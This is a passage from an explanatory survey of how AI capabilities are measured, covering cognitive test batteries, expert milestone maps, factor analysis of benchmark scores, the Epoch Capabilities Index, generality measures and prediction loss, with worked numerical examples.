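The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes which abilities go together in people. Someone who can do calculus can almost always remember an address until the evening, so an examiner doesn't need to check. But GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage. The correlations that make a short test informative for people may not hold for machines, so a tester who relies on them could credit a machine with abilities it lacks. This is a reason to test every function separately, but it also casts doubt on whether human research has identified the right functions to separate.

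Turn Bench won a prize for measuring executive functions, but its designer doubts that its scores mean the same for models as for people. In the designer's view, human and machine intelligence correspond reasonably well in behaviour but not at all in their internal workings. The designer also points out that decades of research connect people's test results with success at work, while little comparable evidence exists for language models. So even when a model fails a planning game much as an impatient person would, the failure may predict something different about its work.

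Burnell and colleagues accept much of this. They think that some parts of human cognition probably do not matter for machines, and that machines will probably have abilities missing from the list. Some systems already perceive their surroundings with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and others generate images directly. They added text perception as a separate category because language models take in text directly, whereas people can perceive it only through another sense, such as sight or (with braille) touch. They present the scheme as a starting point for others to revise.

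Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as a tenth of the total score. Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately from the cognitive faculties, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. GPT-5's speed score of 3 out of 10 could rise if its developer bought faster computers, with no change in what the model can learn.

Test categories based on human cognition seem well suited to showing whether a system lacks an ability that people have. A system that can't learn by watching has a real limit, however it works internally. These categories are worse at revealing abilities that people don't have, since nobody would think to write the tests. A system that learned quickly from data no human can perceive could have a mediocre profile and still be a very capable learner.

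### The model and its tools

Companies usually offer a model as part of a product that also includes standing instructions, tools such as web search, and sometimes other AI systems that the model can call on. A tester has to decide whether to test the model alone or the whole product.

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools. Companies often do not disclose how their systems work, and the parts may be hard to separate, so isolating the model will become less practical. A score for the model alone would also poorly predict how the product performs. They add that the human brain also has modules, and nobody tries to exclude one when testing a person.

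They acknowledge two difficulties with letting a model use tools. First, its measured intelligence will depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Second, a tool may replace the ability the test was meant to measure. If a system can look up historical events online, a history quiz measures its ability to search rather than its memory. They would decide test by test which tools to allow, and would at least give the people in the comparison the same tools.

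Equal access to tools makes the comparison fair, but it leaves unclear how much the model contributed to the score. On the scheduling benchmark, for example, a model that could run code might call the freely available program that calculates the best schedule and score close to 100 on the largest problems. That score would accurately describe the product's performance but would be misleading as a measure of the model's planning. Running the test with and without the program would measure both.

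The ARC Prize Foundation has tried something similar by keeping separate leaderboards. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, it excludes custom harnesses from its official leaderboard and lists them on a community one. The foundation does not normally verify the community scores and warns against treating them as evidence of progress towards AGI. It also expects companies to adopt the best community ideas in their own software and eventually in their models, so the boundary between model and tool will keep moving.

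Removing the tool is less helpful when the test measures learning, because a system that learns by writing notes loses what it has learned without them. It may be more useful to find out who did the learning. It seems reasonable to count notes that a system wrote after its own mistakes, since they come from its own experience. The programs that GPT-6 Luna stored in the Continual-ARC tests are a mixed case, because the model wrote them but the experimenters had the idea of keeping them.

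## Expert judgement about which cognitive functions are missing

A test battery can show that a system lacks a function, but not how much else would change if the system gained it, though experts may have a view on that. In *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), Cremer and Whittlestone proposed asking experts which abilities current AI methods lack, and then working out which of these missing abilities hold back the most others. They call such an ability a "canary", after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of bad air.

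### How the warning-sign method works

Most earlier surveys asked experts when advanced AI would arrive. Cremer and Whittlestone give these surveys little weight, because the respondents had no training in forecasting and because a date does not explain why two experts disagree. They prefer asking experts about their own fields. A machine-learning researcher can describe the limits of methods they use every day, and a psychologist can name human abilities that machines lack.

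The interviewers turn each limitation into a milestone. For example, if an expert complains that networks cannot keep learning as new data arrives, continual learning becomes a milestone. At a workshop, experts from different fields then draw an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would make progress on the second more likely. They look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, since progress on those could soon lead to progress on many others.

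*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) added bottlenecks, which may have few outgoing arrows but are the only route to something important. Its example is election manipulation by automated social media accounts. If voters leave a conversation once they notice they are talking to a program, better language processing might be the one advance the manipulators still need.

In the first trial, Cremer and Whittlestone looked for warning signs of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that performs like an average adult on the cognitive measures needed for economically relevant tasks. They drew on interviews with 25 experts: nine in machine learning, five computer scientists specialising in AI, three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two mathematicians, and one each from animal cognition, neuroscience, neuro-informatics and engineering. One interview question was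 what deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, would never be able to do.

The experts' answers produced 34 milestones. Some concern language and reasoning, such as grammar, reading comprehension and mathematical reasoning. Many concern learning, including learning from little data, learning continuously and learning how to learn. Others are hard to test, such as conscious perception, or depend more on researchers than on the system, such as interpretability (people's ability to understand a network's internal workings). Several overlap because Cremer and Whittlestone kept each expert's own terms. The list fits well with Yudkowsky's prediction that people would propose quite different signs of general AI.

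Cremer and Whittlestone identified two candidate warning signs in 2020. One was symbol-like representation, the ability to describe things in separate, abstract parts. A system that represents "red" and "cube" separately can combine each with other concepts to describe a red ball or a blue cube. They expected this ability to support grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and memory. The other was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge so that the system can retrieve, reuse and update it. The 2021 version added a third, the ability to reason about things that are not visible in a scene, such as someone's intentions.

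In the trial, however, Cremer and Whittlestone skipped the workshop and drew the arrows themselves. The choice of warning signs therefore depends on the judgement of two people, although the list of milestones reflects the views of 25 experts. They acknowledge this and call the results preliminary.

### How one wrong link changes the result

A graph of five functions is enough to show how much depends on the arrows. Four of the links below follow Cremer and Whittlestone's reasoning, and the second is added for the example:

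- abstract representation → flexible memory
- abstract representation → analogical reasoning
- flexible memory → analogical reasoning
- flexible memory → continual learning
- flexible memory → reinterpretation (revising old conclusions in light of new information)

Flexible memory has the most outgoing links, so it becomes the warning sign. Suppose the last link is wrong and reinterpretation depends directly on abstract representation instead of on memory.

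| Function | Outgoing links as drawn | Outgoing links after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Abstract representation** | 2 | 3 |
| **Flexible memory** | 3 | 2 |
| **Each of the other three** | 0 | 0 |

One correction to the graph has changed the warning sign, and counting indirect effects does not solve the problem. In the original graph, abstract representation leads directly or indirectly to all four other functions, and memory leads to three. But if a system can remember things without abstract representations, perhaps by saving whole conversations as text, the link from abstract representation to memory disappears, and abstract representation then leads to only one function.

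Counting also treats every link as equally strong. Cremer and Whittlestone use a type of graph that allows each link to have a weight, but they did not assign any. If memory's three links each had a weight of 0.2 and representation's two each had 0.8, the totals would be 0.6 and 1.6, so representation would lead even in the original graph.

Overlapping milestones cause a similar difficulty. Flexible memory has separate arrows to continual learning and to learning from changing data, and Cremer and Whittlestone justify both arrows with the same sentence. Someone who considers the two kinds of learning a single ability would draw only one arrow. Splitting a milestone into several parts could also create a new warning sign, even if the facts stayed the same.

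### The 2020 milestones in late 2026

Six years later, AI systems have plainly reached some of these milestones, while researchers still argue about others.

| Status in late 2026 | Milestones from 2020 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Plainly met** | Grammar, reading comprehension, mathematical reasoning | GPT-5 had full marks for reading, writing and mathematics in 2025; AI has since settled famous open problems |
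| **Met in some settings** | Exploring and learning in self-directed ways, acting without clear rewards | GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games |
| **In dispute** | Flexible memory, continual learning, learning from little data | Results depend on the method and on what counts as learning |
| **No agreed test** | Conscious perception | None that would settle the question |

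The milestone for mathematics was being able to develop, identify and search for proofs and to follow logical deduction. Some systems have clearly reached it, because they have proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades.

Continual learning is harder to judge, partly because it covers several abilities, and treating it as a single milestone hides the differences between them. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating a small language model, Qwen3-8B. In one experiment, the model learned to use tools, then to answer questions about finance, then about biology. A method that rewrites the model's instructions raised the model's finance score by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all of the gain vanished when the method moved on to biology. Only one method finished at or above the model's starting score on all three tasks.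 It trained the model on the new task while keeping it close to its previous version. But methods of this type struggled to replace outdated facts, and reinforcement learning did this better.

Forgetting, the classic obstacle to continual learning, seems to have become less severe in large models. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), further training on newer web text also improved five of six models' answers to questions about earlier material. *Thomson* (2026) cautions that large models tend to lose particular abilities slowly, which is harder to detect than the sudden collapse seen in small networks. In *ForgetBench*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly edited models' knowledge and found a tension between retaining the edits for a long time and generalising well from them. In all three cases, developers or researchers chose the new material and ran the training,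 so the results provide little evidence about whether a system can learn from its own experience while in use.

Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* tests that more directly, with 301 tasks in six sequences. Tasks in a sequence share something learnable, such as the layout of a codebase or an opponent's strategy in a game. The top systems gained from experience, but according to the benchmark's abstract, agents often relied too heavily on what they had just seen or failed to reuse what they knew. Keeping earlier tasks in the model's input worked better than specialised memory software. The leading entries used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have overtaken.

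Whether AI can learn from little data depends on which stage of learning one measures. Dwarkesh Podcast's *the next paradigm* puts language models' data efficiency during training at a millionth of a person's. But *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* says trained models often match human efficiency when they learn a new pattern from a few examples in the prompt. Both could be true. A person also brings years of experience to a new task, so the comparison at the prompt seems fairer for predicting how quickly a finished system will learn a job. The training figure is more useful for judging how well the underlying algorithm learns.

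Experts also disagree about whether continual learning is a necessary milestone. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever considered its absence a major obstacle to general AI. A post on the AI newsletter Interconnects argues instead that continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. But he considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, his and Javed's algorithm.

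### Did the abilities arrive in the expected order?

Children can remember yesterday's events long before they can prove a theorem, but AI systems reached expert level in mathematics while people still disagreed about whether those systems had a usable long-term memory. This order doesn't contradict the links that Cremer and Whittlestone explained, because they connected mathematics to symbol-like representation, not to flexible memory. But it shows that flexible memory, the milestone with the most outgoing arrows, need not arrive early. Someone who waited for it before taking AI seriously would have missed the mathematics results.

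Their prediction about memory looks better in one respect, because memory did enable another ability, as they had expected. They reasoned that a system needs to remember its past actions and rewards to plan when rewards come late. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning between moves and summarise older material. But this gain took only a change of settings, which somebody watching for a research breakthrough in memory could easily have overlooked.

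The map's accuracy therefore depends on what counts as flexible memory. If long inputs and saved notes count, systems had a useful form of it before they mastered the games, and the warning sign worked. If flexible memory requires lasting changes to the model's parameters, systems gained some of the abilities that were supposed to depend on it without having it. Cremer and Whittlestone's definition allows either reading, so people need to agree on a test for a milestone before they can use it as a warning.

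The same problem is worse for symbol-like representation. It may well have come before grammar and mathematics, as the map predicts, but testers can recognise a correct proof much more easily than they can tell whether a network has the right kind of internal representation. If they infer the representation only after the network produces a proof, they get no advance warning that it could do so.

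An arrow from one milestone to another means only that progress on the first makes progress on the second more likely, so a single surprise cannot refute it either. Cremer and Whittlestone accept that testing the method's accuracy would mean using it and tracking its predictions over time.

### Rating AI research against the human brain

Other researchers have started from the brain instead of from interviews. *Advances and Challenges in Foundation Agents* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys research on AI agents. One chapter, which the online magazine RealKM reprinted as *Advances & challenges in foundation agents* (2025), goes through the main brain regions and rates how far AI research has developed the functions associated with each.

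| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| **1: well developed** | Visual recognition, language, basic hearing |
| **2: partially developed** | Planning and reasoning, decision-making, attention, learning from rewards |
| **3: underexplored** | Lifelong learning, memory for personal experiences, switching strategies, emotion, internal drives |

Liu and colleagues took the brain functions from neuroscience textbooks and other sources, then assigned the levels themselves. They give a short reason for each rating but describe no panel of judges or scoring rule. They give hearing level 1, for example, because speech recognition works well, although they say picking out one voice in a noisy room remains very hard for AI. Another group could reasonably have given it level 2.

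The scale also mixes how well AI performs a function with how much researchers have studied it. Regulation of the body's internal state gets level 3 mainly because most AI systems have no body. Lifelong learning got the same level in 2025, but by 2026 its rating as underexplored was out of date, even if the ability is still weak. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes a growing amount of research on agents that improve from their own experience during use.

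Liu and colleagues' low rating for lifelong learning agrees with the 2020 interviews and with GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage. This agreement is some evidence of a real gap in the systems of the time, but weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because researchers in this field read the same literature and usually start from human abilities, as DeepMind did with its ten faculties.

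### Using expert maps alongside tests

Experts can identify an important gap before anyone has built a test for it, so their lists of missing functions are a good guide to which tests to build next. Their claims about which abilities depend on others can also be tested. If experts think memory limits planning, a tester can give the same model better memory and repeat the planning test, along with tests of abilities that the experts do not link to memory. The research group Epoch AI has a suitable set-up, in which agents play the same game ten times and can keep specific information only by taking notes. Varying how much an agent can keep would show how much its play depends on memory.

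A map of AI milestones is more dangerous when people use it to decide what they can ignore. Cremer and Whittlestone would rather watch some milestones that turn out not to matter than miss an important one, so they suggest a low threshold for calling something a warning sign. A low threshold helps if people misjudge which milestone on the map matters most, but not if an ability develops in a way the map doesn't include. They also assume some delay between a warning sign and what follows, and acknowledge that it could be very short.

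A lack of progress on a warning sign is therefore poor evidence that a system's other abilities are not improving. Testers should keep measuring those abilities directly, including the ones experts expect to emerge last.

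## Statistical analysis of scores across many benchmarks

Cremer and Whittlestone's arrows are based on opinions about which abilities go together. Researchers can also investigate this by analysing many models' scores on many tests, as psychologists do with people. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on others, and attributed the pattern to a general factor. If AI models show a similar pattern, a model's scores on a few tests could reveal a lot about how it would do on tests it has never taken.

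### How to extract a general factor

The analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. The scores below are invented, and the last column contains the result of the calculation.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Reading | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 20 | 10 | 60 | 60 | −2.2 |
| **B** | 40 | 30 | 50 | 70 | −0.9 |
| **C** | 60 | 20 | 70 | 90 | 0.9 |
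| **D** | 80 | 40 | 80 | 80 | 2.2 |

Tests differ in difficulty and in how widely they spread the models' scores, so the analyst first standardises each score by subtracting the test's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Model A scored 20 in mathematics, where the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 22.4, so its standardised score is −1.34. The analyst then correlates the tests. Mathematics has a correlation of 0.8 with each of the other three tests. Science and reading have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.4 with coding. All six correlations are positive, the pattern Spearman noticed.

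Principal component analysis then finds the weighted total of the test scores that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The weights here are 0.58 for mathematics, 0.44 for coding and 0.48 each for science and reading. The resulting general scores have a variance of 2.93. Each of the four standardised tests has a variance of 1, so this first component explains 2.93/4, or 73 per cent, of the total variation. Factor analysis, a related method, is meant to separate what the tests share from what is specific to each, so the percentages from the two methods are not strictly comparable.

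A fifth model, E, is a specialist that scores 100 in mathematics, 0 in coding, 40 in science and 50 in reading. With E included, mathematics has a correlation of −0.1 with each of the other tests. The first component explains only 62 per cent of the variation and gives mathematics a small negative weight. A second component, made up almost entirely of mathematics, explains another 24 per cent. Although E has the best mathematics score of the five models, it has the lowest general score, −2.6.

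In a table of a hundred models, one specialist would barely change the weights, but its own general score would still be low. That score fairly describes how broad E's skills are. But a system that had mastered mathematics from very few examples, and had not yet been trained on anything else, could have the same row of scores.

### What factor studies of language models have found

The early studies disagreed about how many factors explain models' benchmark scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Ryan Burnell and his colleagues analysed 29 models on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, and found three related factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension explained the most shared variance (33 per cent) and had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Ilić and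 Gignac (2024) found a factor that influenced every test they used and explained about 66 per cent of the variance across 591 models.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto forecast performance from a few components that summarise a model's scores across many benchmarks. Researchers usually measure how ability grows with computation by training a series of models of increasing size, which is expensive. Ruan and colleagues instead analysed about 100 existing models. Three components explained about 97 per cent of the variation in the models' benchmark scores. Within a model family, the component scores rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation, and families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned computation into capability. The researchers could therefore use smaller models to predict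 how larger ones would do on harder tasks.

Three studies from 2026 report a strong first component or factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* uses a few older benchmarks, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* uses ten widely cited ones, and *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, the newest, uses a much larger set of tests for AI agents.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
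|---|---|---|---|
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, same harness | 8 | 54 | 73.7% |
| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, different harnesses | 16 combinations of model and harness | 54 | 67.1% |

The last row suggests that some of the variation comes from the harness, the software around the model. When the harness varied, a second component appeared that explained 10.1 per cent of the variation, and the paper attributes this component to the harness. The harness can have a large effect on a single test, as it did on ARC-AGI-3.

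*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) hid some scores from a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks and estimated them from the rest, which is harder than explaining scores that are already known. Two dimensions gave the best predictions, and 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlated positively with the first. This is good evidence that today's models differ largely in overall level. It also means that most of those benchmarks repeat information the others already provide, which is a little discouraging for anyone hoping to detect something new.

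### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Few models have taken all the same tests, and the tests that separated models in 2023 are mostly too easy now. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with both problems by estimating how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which comes from the theory behind school examinations:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

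C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates models. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent.

Two models that were tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if other models link them. Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 0.1, and models X and Z have no benchmark in common. On the easy benchmark, X scores 50 per cent and model Y scores 88 per cent, which puts Y 20 points above X. Y scores 50 per cent on the hard benchmark, so the hard benchmark is 20 points more difficult than the easy one. If Z scores 88 per cent on the hard benchmark, it is 20 points above Y and 40 above X. Epoch does this for all its models and benchmarks at once and reports a range of plausible values for each.

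A benchmark's slope affects how well its scores distinguish between models. WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning programs for unusual data, has the same difficulty as ARC-AGI (145.4), but its slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20 to 80 per cent on WeirdML, compared with about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of nearly equal ability, while WeirdML is informative over a wider range of ability.

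Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169. According to Epoch, the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At that rate, a model released 15 months after GPT-5 would score about 168, so Fable 5.2 is about 6 points above the trend, though it is only one model.

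A single number also hides differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, when its overall score was 166. Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind overall but scored 167 for software. Scores can also change after release as Epoch adds results and revises its method, and Astra's overall score later rose to 169.

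### Three measures that accelerated and one that did not

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress: the ECI, an index of mathematics benchmarks, an index built from WeirdML V2, and the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take people. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each measure's record and checked how well they predicted the later part.

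For three of the measures, two straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line there means steady doubling. For the remaining measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted the whole record best.

Epoch suggests that this may be because a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, and because developers have not concentrated their reinforcement learning on that kind of work. WeirdML V2 also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. Epoch adds that the other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well, so progress may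 not have sped up as much elsewhere.

If the acceleration appears only where developers have trained hardest, it looks more like faster acquisition of particular skills than an improvement in general learning. A better general learner should also improve on WeirdML's deliberately odd tasks. But WeirdML is a single exception with a short record, so it is weak evidence, and leading models have since mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

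Changes in the tests could also have produced some of the acceleration. Many new mathematics and coding benchmarks appeared at about the same time as reasoning models. If the new benchmarks separate models more sharply than the old ones did, and the statistics don't fully correct for this, steady progress will appear to speed up. Epoch estimates a slope for each benchmark to correct for this, but the correction assumes that scores on all of them follow the same kind of S-shaped curve.

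### Rating questions by the abilities they demand

A factor shows that scores on different tests are correlated but doesn't explain why. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou and colleagues instead rated what each question demands, using 18 scales with written criteria. Most of the scales concern abilities or fields of knowledge, such as logical reasoning or natural science. Another rates how unusual the question is, because a familiar question may require only memory. A language model applied the criteria to questions from 63 tasks, giving a 0 when a question made no demand on an ability.

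Testers can then work out a model's ability on each scale from the questions it gets right. Its level is roughly the demand at which its chance of success falls to one half. A model with a level of 4.5 for logical reasoning but only 2.5 for natural science will probably fail a chemistry question that demands 2 for reasoning and 4 for science. Unlike a percentage score on a chemistry test, the ratings show that the model fell short in science rather than reasoning.

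Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program on the ratings of past questions and on whether a given model had answered them correctly. The program could then estimate the model's chance of success on a new question from the question's ratings alone. They tested it on 15 language models, including on tasks and whole benchmarks that they had left out of its training. It beat predictors that worked directly from the question's text, and its advantage was greatest on the unfamiliar material.

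These ratings also show which abilities a set of benchmarks leaves out. If no question demands more than level 1 of an ability, even a perfect score is weak evidence of that ability. But the ratings only cover abilities that someone has included among the scales, and the model that does the rating can make mistakes. The predictions would also become outdated for a system that learns during use.

### Measuring capability and generality separately

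A general factor describes a group of models. Its strength shows how closely their scores move together, and a model's general score shows where it stands in the group. Neither shows whether a single system's ability is even across tasks. In 2021, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues introduced a measure of this evenness that needs no comparison group. Dhar and colleagues build on it to argue that testers can measure how general a system is without assuming that the system has a hidden quantity called intelligence.

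The measure requires a difficulty rating, h, for each task, and the share of tasks at that difficulty that the system solves, ψ(h). Then:

capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread: S = √( 2 ∫ h · ψ(h) dh − Ψ² )

generality: Γ = 1 / S

A system that solves everything up to a certain difficulty and nothing beyond it has a spread of zero and therefore infinite generality. Spread increases when a system fails easy tasks while solving harder ones. For example, take two systems and tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10:

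| | Even system | Patchy system |
|---|---|---|
| **Tasks solved** | All up to difficulty 4, half from 4 to 6, none above | Half at every difficulty |
| **Capability Ψ** | 4 + 1 = 5 | 5 |
| **∫ h · ψ(h) dh** | 8 + 5 = 13 | 25 |
| **Spread S** | √(26 − 25) = 1 | √(50 − 25) = 5 |
| **Generality Γ** | 1 | 0.2 |

If the tasks are evenly distributed over the range, both systems score 50 per cent. But the patchy one might solve every spatial puzzle and fail every verbal one, regardless of difficulty.

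Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 48 people with 12 simple computer programs on a test of continuing sequences of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic patterns were specialists. They had high capability but lower generality than most of the people, because they solved some difficult sequences and failed easy ones of another kind. In a separate test, 496 people tried to solve mazes. Some of them were very general, but looking for a strong factor would not have revealed this, because no single factor explained more than about 12 per cent of the variation.

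High generality does not imply high ability, since a system that reliably solves only the easiest tasks also has it. The result also depends on how difficulty is rated. If the ratings reflect what people find hard, a machine that has difficulty with different tasks will look inconsistent. A tester could also apply the measure to learning by giving the system unfamiliar tasks and rating each task's difficulty by how much there is to learn.

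### Is there such a thing as an IQ for AI?

Factor studies show that AI models' scores on different tests are correlated. Some critics say that AI has nothing like IQ, because its abilities have arrived in an order nobody would expect from people. Programs mastered chess long before conversation, and language models passed professional exams while still miscounting the letters in a word. The correlations refute this objection if it means that scores on different tests are unrelated, but the objection is stronger as a warning about how to interpret the shared factor.

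The factor depends on which models and tests the analyst includes. Among schoolchildren aged 5 to 18, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age, even though they are separate traits. Similarly, a table that includes both tiny and very large models will produce a strong factor because larger models tend to be better at everything. Adding people to the table can make a single scale fit poorly. Most people find the original ARC puzzles easy and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many language models have shown the opposite pattern, so no single ranking of the tests by difficulty fits both groups.

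Analysts can check for this by repeating the calculation on narrower groups and on models they left out. *CogBattery* (2026) sets up a strict version of the check, with 54 models from 23 families and 13 tasks. It leaves out one whole family at a time and predicts that family's scores from the other families' scores. Models in a family share much of their training, so leaving out only one model would make the prediction too easy.

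Targeted training can also create correlations between benchmark scores. If every developer trains its models for the same popular benchmarks in coding, mathematics and science, and richer developers do more of it, the scores will rise together even if practice in one field does nothing for the others. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for benchmarks, and sees some evidence that makers of openly available models do so more. It runs some tests itself and collects independent results, which helps correct for developers publishing only their best scores but not for training for the test. Tasks that nobody has trained for are a better check. Models near the top of the ECI also do well on ARC-AGI-3, which suggests that at least part of the shared factor is real ability.

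Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured how much contamination affects such a scale. Removing the benchmarks suspected of contamination left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. But it changed the distances between models enough to alter Zhu's estimate of how fast quality-adjusted AI prices fall by 0.49 log points a year, when the original estimate was 0.73. Contamination can therefore make an estimated rate of progress unreliable even when it barely affects a ranking based on the same scores.

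More fundamentally, the distances are uncertain because capability has no natural unit. Epoch intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but the size of each step depends on the S-shaped curve it chose, and another curve could fit the scores about as well while stretching part of the scale. Perfect scores are especially hard to place because the curve never reaches 100 per cent, so Epoch counts them as 99.9 per cent. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, that places a model about 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while counting them as 99 per cent would place it about 22 points above. Other results dilute the effect, but Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that it still matters.

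Epoch replies that ECI scores are arbitrary numbers but comparisons between them are useful, and that other quantities need not rise in step with them. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so the same progress can be a straight line on one chart and an exponential curve on the other. Changing the scale doesn't alter which model is ahead, but it can alter whether progress appears to be speeding up. Claims that AI is speeding up are less secure unless they hold on several scales, so it matters that Epoch checked four.

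A high general score may also predict less about a model than a high IQ does about a person. Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work and reported the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the models met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI. A person who outscored almost everyone on tests of mathematics, science and programming would probably have met it.

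A factor drawn from existing tests cannot reveal an ability that none of them requires, and this is the method's most serious limitation for finding hidden learners. If every benchmark resets the system after each question, the general score contains no information about continual learning, however many benchmarks go into it. Epoch's index also excludes any model with fewer than four scores between 10 and 90 per cent. The kind of system Byrnes worries about, which learns well but so far knows almost nothing, would score near zero on everything and be left out.

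The best approach is to add tests that require learning and to examine exceptions as well as the general score. A model with an ECI of 150 should score about 59 per cent on WeirdML. If it scored 90 per cent, the cause might be contamination or special training, or it might be an ability that the other benchmarks do not measure. A tester could tell these apart by giving the model fresh tasks of the same kind. Such exceptions may be the most informative scores for detecting general learning capability, although analysts who want a single number tend to treat them as noise.

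## Prediction loss as a general measure

Factor analysis can only detect abilities that someone has written a test for. Prediction loss, which measures how well a language model predicts text it has not seen, needs no test questions. Developers have long used it to guide training. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt it as a shared measure of progress.

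### How to calculate loss and perplexity

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, the tester looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results over the whole text. The average is the cross-entropy loss, L, and perplexity is the same quantity on another scale:

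L = −(1/N) Σ ln p_i

perplexity = e^L

N is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability the model gave to token i. Suppose a text begins with "She" and continues "drank hot tea".

| Token | Probability | −ln p | −log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| **drank** | 1/8 | 2.08 | 3 |
| **hot** | 1/4 | 1.39 | 2 |
| **tea** | 1/2 | 0.69 | 1 |
| **Average** | | 1.39 | 2 |

The loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is e^1.39, or about 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. If the model had given "tea" a probability of one in a thousand, the loss would have been 3.46. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0, but no model achieves that on real text because what people write isn't fully predictable.

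### Why predicting text amounts to compressing it

The last column of the table shows how many bits each token would take in a compressed message between a sender and a receiver who have identical copies of the model. After "She drank hot", the model gives "tea" a probability of 1/2, "coffee" 1/4, and "milk" and "soup" 1/8 each. The sender can then use the code 0 for tea, 10 for coffee, 110 for milk and 111 for soup. The receiver's copy makes the same predictions, so the receiver knows which code stands for which word.

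A token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to encode. If the three words in "drank hot tea" have probabilities 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, the phrase takes 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 bits. An ordinary text file would use 104 bits for those 13 characters. A better predictor gives the right tokens higher probabilities and so produces shorter messages. Conversely, any good compression scheme implies a set of probabilities.

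To compress text well, a model has to find regularities in it, and these come from every subject people write about. Predicting what follows "17 × 24 =" requires arithmetic, and predicting the last line of a computer program requires some idea of what the program is for. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge body of data.

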